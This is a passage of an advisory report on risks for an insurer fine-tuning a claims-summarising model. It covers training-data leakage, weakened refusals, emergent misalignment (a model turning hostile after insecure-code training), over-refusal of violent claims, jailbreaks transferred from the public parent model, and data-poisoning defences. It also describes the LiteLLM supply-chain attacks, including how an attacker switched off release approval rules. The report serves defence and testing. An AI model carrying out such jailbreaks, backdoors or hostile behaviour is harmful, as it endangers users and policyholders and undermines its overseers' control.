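| Szep and colleagues | Writing follow-up plans from discharge summaries, same model | 6 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solving maths problems, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8 | 14.0 | 2.2 |

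The discharge summaries match the insurer's claims most closely, in both number and type of task. The model scored 52.3 on them before fine-tuning, so differential privacy preserved about 92% of the improvement. On the pathology reports it preserved less than half, probably because there were only 2,553 of them, so the noise averaged out over fewer records. But the follow-up plans were scored on similarity of meaning, and a plan with the wrong dose can still score well. The insurer should check the amounts and dates in its summaries separately.

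In the maths experiment, DP-SGD also raised training time and memory use by about half, which would add $3 to the computing cost of the insurer's two-hour run. Finding settings that work would take much more of an engineer's time, since Szep and colleagues found the method unstable. DP-SGD also can't protect against hostile model code, which could switch it off.

Another option is to fine-tune normally, then train the model to prefer versions of its text in which the personal details are masked. Szep and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model. The number of names it completed in their strongest test fell from 48 to 3, while its task score fell from 73.9 to 70.1. With differential privacy instead, the model completed 50 names. However, the preference training may only teach the model to withhold what it remembers. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization,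 extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which further fine-tuning made ChatGPT reproduce parts of newspaper articles from its earlier training. The insurer should therefore not let outsiders download or fine-tune its model.

If only claims staff can use the assistant, and they can already open the claims, removing identifiers and training only on the summaries is probably enough. If customers or repair garages can query it, the insurer should also try differential privacy and adopt it if the summaries remain accurate.

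### Losing the habit of refusing

Fine-tuning can make a public model refuse fewer dangerous requests, even if none of the training examples is harmful. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qi and colleagues first showed this in 2023 by fine-tuning models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They also found that ten deliberately harmful examples could be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

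In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models that had refused nearly every harmful request answered up to 85.7% of such requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The results were similar whether the researchers chose the examples at random or for how strongly they conflicted with safety training. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so an ordinary test of skill would do little to reveal the weakened safeguards.

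Guo and colleagues traced the change mainly to the last layers of the model. The internal signal for refusing remained after fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. This would explain why a few refusal examples restored the behaviour, and why starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the number of harmful answers without any training. LoRA helped when there was little fine-tuning data but less as the amount grew, so the insurer shouldn't rely on it with 20,000 records.

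Adding refusals to the training data helps but may not fully restore a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 5,000 general examples, and the models then answered 82% and 74% of harmful test requests. Mixing in 1,000 examples of refusals cut these figures to 32% and 29%.

A claims assistant has to summarise arson, assault and fatal accidents, and a model trained on too many refusals may refuse to summarise some of these claims. To reduce this risk, the insurer could train the model on a few hundred refusals together with normal summaries of violent claims. But teaching a model to accept harmless requests that it used to refuse may also make it accept harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) investigates when this happens. The insurer needs to test whether the model refuses harmless requests and whether it accepts harmful ones.

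If only the insurer's claims staff use the assistant, there is only a modest risk if it stops refusing harmful requests, since few of them will ask it how to make a weapon. The risk is much greater if the insurer uses the same model in a public chatbot.

### Emergent misalignment

Re-training can also change a model in ways that have little to do with its new task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions began to express a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment. Unlike a loss of refusals, it can produce harmful answers to harmless requests.

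*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open-weight models. The study compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, using neutral unfinished sentences such as one about being betrayed by a friend. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. On that evidence, the insurer's 8-billion-parameter model is at low risk.

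But the type of data may matter as much as the model's size. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. An insurer's records could also contain bad conduct, such as letters from handlers who routinely misled customers about what their policies covered, and the assistant would learn from them. The insurer should leave out claims it lost on appeal and records from handlers it has disciplined.

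The misalignment usually appeared late in training. One model had learned 93.3% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment was measurable. In five of the seven runs that produced misaligned models, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. The insurer can save a checkpoint every few hundred updates and use the earliest one that summarises claims well enough.

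Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of this recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length. If a model fails its tests, going back to an earlier checkpoint is safer than repairing it with a few good examples.

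### Attacks that carry over from the public parent

Anyone can download the insurer's base model and spend months looking for inputs that get past its safeguards, known as jailbreaks, without the insurer seeing a single request. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for jailbreaks that made eight public models answer harmful requests, then measured how often these also worked on five fine-tuned versions of each model. They did not query the fine-tuned versions during the search.

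With a standard search method, 9% to 40% of attempts worked on both parent and descendant, depending on the base model. A method designed for this purpose raised the success rate to between 63% and 89%. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the size the insurer uses, the rate rose from 12% to 76%. Fine-tuning had probably also weakened the descendants' refusals, but that can't explain most of the result, because well-known generic jailbreaks rarely worked on the same models. The models all date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may be more resistant.

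The type of fine-tuning made little difference to the purpose-built attack, which worked 66% to 85% of the time on models tuned with LoRA and 54% to 76% of the time on models trained further on human preferences. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in tests on image classifiers, knowing the public parent's weights was as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about the target.

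These tests measured harmful answers and did not include attempts to get a claim approved. A fraudster could still use the same approach to look for wording that makes the parent model summarise a weak claim favourably, then put that wording in a real claim. A claims handler should read the original documents before approving any large payout.

Hiding the parent model's name gives only limited protection. Jailbreaks developed on the wrong parent worked less well, but often still succeeded more than 60% of the time. A developer who planned to steal data could also build in a secret question whose answer identifies the model's descendants. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two models, which gave the identifying answer 99% and 81% of the time. The insurer loses nothing by leaving the parent's name off its website, but it should still tell regulators and customers who ask.

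Most of the defences that Tan and colleagues tried had little effect, and a filter for unnatural text stopped nothing. They cut the success rate to between 18% and 31% by secretly rearranging and rescaling the parent's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that left its answers unchanged. This is surprising because a jailbreak that works on the original must also work on the rearranged model until fine-tuning begins, so the protection must come from a difference in how the two models then learn. The researchers acknowledge that someone with the protected weights might be able to undo the protection. The insurer should wait for others to confirm the result before relying on it.

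The case for keeping the fine-tuned weights private is stronger, because it prevents outsiders from attacking the assistant directly on their own computers or running unlimited extraction attempts. The insurer loses little by doing so, since it has no business reason to publish a claims model.

It should also limit how many requests each account can make. Zhang and colleagues collected at least 100,000 answers, 2,000 for each of 50 or more opening words, to recover most of the questions from a prepared model. An insurer that processes 1,000 claims a day would take more than three months to make that many requests, so a sudden burst from one account should be easy to notice. An attacker who spread the requests over time and across many accounts would be harder to spot.

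### Testing again after every run

The insurer should repeat its safety tests whenever it fine-tunes, even if it has only added last month's claims. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares each fine-tuned model with its base model and with a control trained on harmless data. Without these comparisons, the insurer might blame its own training for a fault that was already in the base model, or mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for a problem with its records.

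For the leakage test, an engineer can invent 100 policyholders with phone numbers and add 50 of them to a copy of the training data, some once and others ten times, leaving the other 50 out. The engineer then trains a separate model on this copy and tries to extract all 100 numbers from it. The limits below are suggestions for an internal assistant.

| Test | Compare with | Don't release the model if |
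|---|---|---|
| Give the text before each invented phone number and sample ten answers | The 50 numbers kept out of training | Any number from the training data comes out |
| Make 300 harmful requests | The base model | It answers over five percentage points more of them |
| Ask for summaries of 200 real claims involving violence or death | The base model | It refuses more than two |
| Ask 240 neutral, open-ended questions three times each | The base model and a harmless control | It gives clearly more hostile or deceptive answers |
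| Try 100 jailbreaks that work on the public parent | The base model | More than 20 still work and outsiders can use the assistant |

A model that passes the leakage test may still leak. If none of the 50 numbers comes out, the true leak rate for similar numbers could still be about 6%, and a cleverer attacker might extract more. The computing should cost little for a model of this size. Reading and grading the answers might take an employee two days for the first run, and less for later runs if another model grades the answers first and a person checks the doubtful cases.

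## Keeping dependencies updated without installing a compromised release

The insurer's assistant will depend on hundreds of software packages, which their maintainers will keep changing long after the model is trained. Without updates, known flaws will accumulate, but an insurer that installs every release as soon as it comes out will eventually install a bad one.

### Known flaws in old versions

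The standard advice for opening a pickle file from an untrusted source was long to use PyTorch's weights-only setting. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that, in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially made file could run code despite this setting. Version 2.6, released that January, fixes the flaw, which is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32434. An insurer that had pinned version 2.5.1 and stopped following security news would have kept opening files with a setting that did not protect it.

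Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had a flaw that let strangers run code on a server without logging in. A fix came out on 31 March 2025, and by 5 May CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting.

The insurer might run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that passes requests to several language models and stores the keys for all of them. In March 2026, after attackers had published malicious releases, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once the team had verified it. Version 1.82.6 contained no malicious code, but LiteLLM later disclosed that it had a different flaw. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, the code that checks a caller's key allowed SQL injection, so an attacker could insert commands to the gateway's database into a request. Anyone who pinned 1.82.6 in March and had not updated since still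 had this serious flaw in the server that held their keys.

### March 2026: an attack through a security scanner

Trivy is a scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run automatically to find known flaws in their software. After a breach that Aqua disclosed on 1 March 2026, the company replaced its credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. Aqua said the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials during the few days the replacement took, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

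On 19 March the attackers, a criminal group known as TeamPCP, published a hostile version of Trivy. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. A tag is a readable label that points to one copy of the code, and anyone with enough access can point it at another copy. Projects that requested the add-on by one of the changed tags therefore ran the attackers' code without changing anything.

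LiteLLM was one of them. Its build pipeline, the automated system that assembles, tests and publishes the software, ran Trivy without a pinned version, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The compromised scanner exposed a token for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, within 13 minutes of each other. Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when an application used the gateway, while 1.82.8 ran it every time Python started, even for an unrelated program. Both collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

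PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine of the malicious LiteLLM versions at 2 hours 32 minutes, during which users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the index, and its figure is consistent with the "at least two hours" given in Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026).

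The download count also gives an idea of how many users had pinned a version. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute:

1,700 × 152 minutes ≈ 258,000 installs

119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

So nearly half of all installs took whatever version was newest, and PyPI's own estimate is 40% to 50%.

Many victims could not tell that the attack had affected them. On 11 August the security company CloudSEK published a reconstruction based on stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. In *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, paddo (2026) reports that it covered more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports only that the releases may have exposed these organisations' credentials. The training-data supplier Mercor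 had confirmed months earlier that it was affected.

### October 2026: an attack through LiteLLM's own pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia lists the changes, including security scans in isolated environments, short-lived publishing credentials in place of permanent ones, and signatures on container images (files that package a program with everything it needs to run). These changes were all in place by October, when attackers published another malicious release.

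The attack began with a mistake on 27 May. Somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes what followed:

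1. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system. There they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. GitHub did not ask for a second login factor, because the owner had already supplied one when creating the token.
2. With the owner's access, the attacker ran code in LiteLLM's internal repositories that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
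3. They tried to make the release system build from a repository of their own. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the change, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off.
4. They started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Step 4 would normally have been harder, because a release needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release, to publish bug fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, though that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

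LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 on 21 October. Like the second March release, it ran hostile code whenever Python started. It stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container images stayed available on one public site until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that site.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. That count includes copies made by mirrors and build caches, so the number of infected machines is unknown, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use at the victims' expense,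 so a company that found out at the end of the working day was too late to change its keys before anyone tried them.

### Who was hit

| How the user got LiteLLM | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the newest version from PyPI during the attack | Compromised | Compromised |
| Installed another package that pulled in the newest LiteLLM | Compromised | Compromised |
| Had pinned an earlier version | Safe | Safe |
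| Ran the official container image under a moving tag such as "latest" | Safe, because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it | Compromised, if they fetched it during the attack |
| Ran an earlier container image by its hash | Safe | Safe |

The second row is easy to miss because some frameworks for building AI agents install LiteLLM automatically, so an insurer could have had it on its servers without choosing it.

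The official container image was safe to use in March but not in October. Both times, users were protected if their software could not change until somebody decided to change it. After March, LiteLLM had made its numbered container tags permanent, but this did not protect users from a bad release published under a new number, and developers move the "latest" tag to each new release by design.

Pinning would not have protected an engineer who updated the pin to 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October, so the insurer also needs a rule about how long to wait before adopting new versions.

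### What the signatures showed

In March the attackers uploaded their files straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. A signed record of how each release was produced could have exposed this. PyPI supports such records for projects that publish through a recognised build system, so users can tell when a release did not come from the project's usual system.

LiteLLM's usual release process produced the compromised release in October. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, observes that its signature and origin therefore both looked correct. As with signed datasets and models, a valid signature showed where the release came from but not whether it was safe. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived ones. These are harder to steal, but they would not have stopped an attacker who already controlled the release process.

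Comparing the release with its public source code would have worked better. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found one extra line in the published source package, which told the build tool to include a folder missing from the public repository. But the version tag pointed to code labelled 1.108.0, and the package matched a later copy except for five edited files. Legitimate releases had four of the same edits. An automatic check for any difference would have flagged those releases too, so someone would have had to read each difference.

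The insurer could more easily compare each release's list of installed files with the previous version's. Version 1.107.0 added three files in the main Python folder, and Python processes two of them automatically at startup. Few packages have a good reason to add a startup file, so the insurer should hold any release that adds one until an engineer has read it.

### A procedure for updates

1. **List every dependency.** Include indirect ones, container images and the tools in the build pipeline. The Trivy attack reached LiteLLM through a tool that was not part of its product.
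2. **Pin each one by hash.** For Python packages this means a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only versions. Container images and GitHub add-ons need hashes as well, because attackers can move tags.
3. **Install from a private mirror.** This is an internal copy of approved packages. Production machines should have no route to the public index. A mirror that fetches the newest version on request gives no protection.
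4. **Subscribe to automatic alerts.** A tool compares the list from step 1 with databases of known flaws every day.
5. **Wait before routine updates.** A week is a reasonable default.
6. **Keep a fast path for urgent fixes.** A named engineer decides within a few hours whether an alert affects the insurer.
7. **Build and test without secrets.** The new version runs first on an isolated machine that holds only fake keys.
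8. **Replace credentials after any exposure.**

PyPI describes settings that make its two main installers ignore any release younger than a chosen age, such as three days. These settings do not apply to container images, so an insurer that relied on them alone could still have fetched the malicious "latest" image in October.

Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. That is sensible, but the insurer should confirm from a published advisory that the fix is real, since an attacker can write "urgent security update" in the notes of a malicious release. It should also still require its second approver to sign off on these faster updates, because LiteLLM's attacker benefited from a rule the company had relaxed to publish fixes faster.

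On the test machine, the engineer watches for connections to unfamiliar addresses and attempts to read the fake keys. This would probably have caught both LiteLLM attacks, since the malicious code tried to send data out soon after it ran. It would miss malware that stays inactive for a month.

Having fewer dependencies also helps. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the official Python package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected, because its developers had written the web requests themselves instead of importing that package. If the insurer uses only one model provider, it could also write its own web requests and might not need LiteLLM.

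### Replacing credentials after an exposure

Both attacks on LiteLLM succeeded because someone had not finished replacing exposed credentials. Aqua replaced its keys over several days while an old one still worked, and LiteLLM left one key active for more than four months.

If a hostile package has run on one of the insurer's machines, uninstalling it is not enough. Datadog recommends treating every credential the machine could reach as stolen, including those it could fetch from a central store. The insurer should disconnect the machine and do the rest of the cleanup from a clean one. Even checking the installed version with Python's package tool on the affected machine would start Python and run the October malware again.

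The insurer should revoke the old keys before issuing new ones, or at least at the same time, even though this will interrupt some services. Datadog would start with credentials that can publish code, control the build pipeline, read shared secrets or create cloud servers, since an attacker can use these to get more credentials. The engineer should then try each old key to confirm that it no longer works. This check would have exposed LiteLLM's mistake in May. Finally, the insurer should rebuild the machine from a clean image and check anything it published while the malware was there.

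### How long to wait

A simple model helps with choosing the waiting period. Suppose the insurer installs every release automatically d days after it appears. Its risk from each release is roughly

R(d) = h · S(d) + q · d

Here h is the chance that a release is hostile, S(d) is the share of hostile releases still undetected after d days, and q is the chance per day that attackers break in through a flaw the release would have fixed. As the insurer waits longer, the first term falls and the second rises.

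Past attacks give an estimate of S. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (November 2025), William Woodruff, a software security engineer, listed ten recent supply-chain attacks. Eight were discovered in less than a week, and only one, the backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils, went unnoticed for more than two weeks. It lasted about five. In 2026 PyPI removed both sets of hostile LiteLLM releases within three hours. It took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine Telnyx, a telephony package that TeamPCP compromised three days after LiteLLM. If the two LiteLLM attacks and the Telnyx attack are added to Woodruff's list, two of the 13 attacks (15%) would have outlasted a one-week wait and one (8%) a two-week wait.

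Nobody has measured h or q for an ordinary package, so the table uses assumed values. In every column, h is one hostile release in 1,000. For a routine update, q is one in 100,000 per day, and in the next column it is ten times higher. The last column is for a publicly known flaw in a server that anyone on the internet can reach, where q is 1% per day. The figures are expected compromises per 100,000 releases.

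| Wait | From hostile releases alone | Total, routine update | Total, exploitation ten times as likely | Total, known flaw in an exposed server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 days | 15 | 22 | 85 | about 7,000 |
| 14 days | 8 | 22 | 148 | about 14,000 |
| 30 days | 8 | 38 | 308 | about 30,000 |

For routine updates, waiting one or two weeks cuts the risk by more than three-quarters, and waiting a month is worse than either. In general, waiting a week is better than not waiting as long as q is less than about an eighth of h. Attackers target some packages much more than others. If one release in 100 were hostile, which may be closer to the true rate for LiteLLM, waiting two weeks would result in 91 compromises, compared with 161 for waiting one week.

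For the exposed server, even a four-hour delay is too long. At 1% per day, it adds about 167 compromises per 100,000, while catching every hostile release would prevent only 100. An hour's test build adds about 42, so it is worth doing only if it catches more than 42% of hostile releases. It is often better to block outside access to the server first, which lowers q immediately and gives the engineer time to test the fix.

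The model includes only attacks that somebody found, so S is probably too low. It treats every compromise as equally harmful, although a stolen cloud key may do more damage than a flaw in a tool that formats dates. It also assumes automatic installation, as in a build pipeline that fetches the newest packages many times a day. An engineer who updated LiteLLM by hand once a week, at a random time, would have had only a 1.5% chance of updating during the window of 2 hours 32 minutes in March.

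### If everybody waited

A common objection to waiting periods is that they work only because other people install the release first and are compromised. If everyone waited a week, attackers might go undetected for a week longer.

The March attack gives this objection some support. Callum McMahon, a research scientist, was the first to raise the alarm, after the malware crashed his computer. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), the crash happened only because a programming error made the malware keep starting copies of itself. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for days, which would have required a longer waiting period.

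However, detection does not have to depend on victims. Researchers and security companies download new packages to examine them, and will do so whether or not anyone else waits. Sonatype reports that its automated tools flagged the March releases within seconds. But it sells those tools, and PyPI still took two and a half hours to act, so the claim does not prove that detection can work without victims. The October case is better evidence, because the first report came from researchers at Upwind, another security company. For Telnyx, PyPI's system automatically quarantined the release after reports from trusted researchers, though more slowly than PyPI responded to LiteLLM.

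The insurer can also help detect compromised releases without risking anything valuable if it runs the isolated test on the day a release appears and waits a week before using the release in production. It should report anything suspicious to PyPI, which received 13 user reports about LiteLLM in March.

### When AI finds flaws faster

Attackers can compare the code before and after a published fix to find the flaw, then write an attack on anyone who has not updated. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but AI agents can now do much of it. After the October attack, LiteLLM cited this risk as the reason for its private registry, where customers get fixes for its most severe flaws before they are published. PyTorchKR reports that enterprise customers already had one such fix before the flaw became public on 27 October. The hostile release also did not reach that registry.

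Faster attacks increase q in the model. When exploitation is ten times as likely, waiting a week only slightly reduces the number of compromises, from 100 to 85. Waiting one day would reduce it to 35 if that is long enough to expose three-quarters of hostile releases. The 2026 attacks suggest that this is realistic, since PyPI removed all three sets of hostile releases within four hours, although three cases are limited evidence.

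Dividing updates into routine and urgent also becomes less reliable. Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and an attacker's AI agent can find such a fix in a release that the insurer has classed as routine. Security fixes also now arrive in bursts. LiteLLM expects to publish a series of them over three to four weeks after a review by the security company Trail of Bits, in a programme run with OpenAI. An insurer that waited a week before installing each one would lack the latest fixes throughout that period.

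The insurer should therefore set the wait according to what an attacker can reach. For a gateway open to the internet, it could wait a day for routine releases and install urgent fixes within hours. For a training machine with no outside connections, a week or two is still reasonable. If the insurer moved the gateway behind its own login system, it could wait longer there too. The login system would also have protected the gateway from strangers trying the SQL injection flaw in the spring.

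## Using several models, datasets and suppliers

The insurer may still have an undetected bad component after all these checks. One way to catch it is to have a second component do the same job. If two fraud classifiers give different results for a claim, at least one is wrong, and a claims handler can review the claim. With three classifiers, the insurer can use the majority result.

Using several models, datasets or suppliers reduces risk only if the components fail for different reasons. If three classifiers have learned the same mistake, their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable. The insurer can vary the data, the models or the suppliers, but whichever it varies, the components will still have something in common.

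| What differs | Example | Fault that a comparison can expose | What the components may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One model for each part of the claims records | Poison in one part | The base model and the training code |
| Models | Two base models and a small classifier judge the same claim | A backdoor in one model's weights | Training records, web text and server software |
| Suppliers | Two companies each sell the insurer a complete assistant | Tampering or a break-in at one company | A base model, a data contractor or a software package |

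The last column is easy to overlook. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used Mercor for training data, so an insurer using models from all three would still have depended on one contractor. If the insurer also accessed the models through a single LiteLLM gateway, one malicious release of LiteLLM could have let an attacker tamper with every answer.

### Splitting the data to limit each record's influence

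Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a way to vary the data that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The insurer could use it for a classifier that sorts claims into twenty categories:

1. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of k parts. With k = 50, the insurer could hash each claim number, divide the result by 50 and use the remainder, which would put about 400 of its 20,000 records in each part.
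2. The insurer trains one model on each part, always with the same random seed and the same order of records.
3. Each model votes on the category of a new claim, and the category with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

Suppose an attacker rewrites one record but can't change its claim number. The rule places each record using only that record's claim number, so the rewritten record stays in its part and the other 49 parts don't change. Training on the same data in the same way produces the same model, so at most one of the 50 votes changes.

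The attacker does most damage by moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of altered records that the result can withstand is

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not. For a vote of 38 to 12, r is 13 under a favourable tie rule, because 13 changed votes would produce a tie at 25 each. Under an unfavourable rule it is 12.

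Levine and Feizi assigned records to parts by their content instead of by a fixed number, so a rewritten record could move from one part to another and change two votes. Under this rule, a 38 to 12 result withstands 12 or 13 added or deleted records but only six rewritten ones.

The insurer can use the guarantee without knowing whether its data is clean. If the vote is 38 to 12 and attackers altered no more than 12 records, the original records would have produced the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have fooled models trained on clean data.

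Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less of it. With 50,000 small photographs in ten classes split among 50 models, the models were right 56% of the time individually and 70% of the time together. For half of the test pictures, the combined prediction could withstand at least nine added or deleted training records. With 250 models, combined accuracy fell to 56% and the number of changes withstood fell to five, because the weaker models disagreed more often. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 1,200 models together reached 96% accuracy, and half of their combined predictions could withstand at least 448 changes.

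*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, no defence can improve on this method by more than a constant factor.

### Known attacks use more than 13 records

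A margin of 13 is small compared with the number of poisoned examples in the attacks described earlier, which used 100 against a shop agent and 250 to teach models to produce gibberish. To withstand 100 altered records, the insurer would need a unanimous vote from at least 200 models, each trained on about 100 records. To withstand 250, it would need 500 models with 40 records each, or about two examples per category.

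The real protection is probably better than the guarantee, which assumes that a single bad record gives the attacker full control of a model. If 100 poisoned records were spread over 50 parts of the training data, each model would be trained on about two. A backdoor that takes 100 examples to learn would probably fail in nearly all of them.

The insurer could also assign records by contributor instead of by claim number. All of a dishonest contractor's examples would then go into the same part and could change only one vote. A 38 to 12 result would withstand 12 dishonest contributors, however many records each had written. But the parts would be less equal in size, and a person with several accounts would count as several contributors.

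### Why the method suits classifiers better than text generators

Voting among fifty models can work when they sort inputs into twenty categories, because they will often agree. It is less useful when they summarise a claim, because they will probably write fifty different summaries, each with one vote.

The models could instead vote on one token at a time and all continue from the winner. But if an attacker changes an early token, every model continues from different text, so the guarantee for a later token holds only if all the earlier guarantees hold too. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tested this with groups of 20 models trained on human preferences. On average, the basic method could guarantee about the first six tokens of an answer if an attacker changed one training record, but less than one token if the attacker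 changed nine. A more elaborate voting rule raised these averages to about eight and one.

Guaranteeing the exact wording is often unnecessary, because a summary can begin with "The" or "A" without harm. Ghitu and Wicker therefore developed a second method, which calculates how many records an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output. They tested it on models that choose which software tool to use, splitting 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuning a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a wrong tool. This is almost the maximum possible when 500 models vote.

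The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. On one GPU, though, each response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, since all 500 models had to run. The models also had only 150 tools to choose from, so the task was closer to classification than to writing a summary.

Splitting the data also worked well against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to promote a chosen person, company or topic. A single model trained on all the data did what the attacker wanted in up to 48.9% of tests. When 20 models, each trained on one part of the data, voted on each token, the highest rate was 5.7%, and the rate fell in all 24 comparisons. Each part was still roughly 10% poison but had only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share.

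All the copies in each experiment started from the same base model. A backdoor already in that model could give the attacker all 500 votes, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. To protect against a bad base model, the insurer would need models with different origins.

### When failures have a common cause

Suppose three models each make the wrong yes-or-no decision on 5% of claims. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

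3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

so the majority is wrong on about 0.7% of claims, seven times less often than a single model.

Now suppose a fifth of each model's failures have a common cause that makes all three fail together. This happens on 1% of claims. On the other 99%, each model fails independently with probability q. Its total failure rate is still 5%, so 0.01 + 0.99q = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 0.0404. The majority is then wrong with probability

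0.01 + 0.99 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) ≈ 0.015

or on about 1.5% of claims. The vote is still much better than one model, but a modest common cause has doubled its error rate. Adding more models with the same common cause could never bring the rate below 1%.

These figures are for accidental mistakes. A fraudster who knows a trigger that works on all three models can put it in every claim, so a common cause of failure that would very rarely occur by accident could defeat the vote every time.

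*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further test cases.

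Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common faults the researchers had analysed by then all affected programs from both universities, so using separate universities did not prevent shared failures. For example, four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

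Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the problem was small, so the tenfold figure may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independence could greatly overstate the reliability of multiple versions, not that multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

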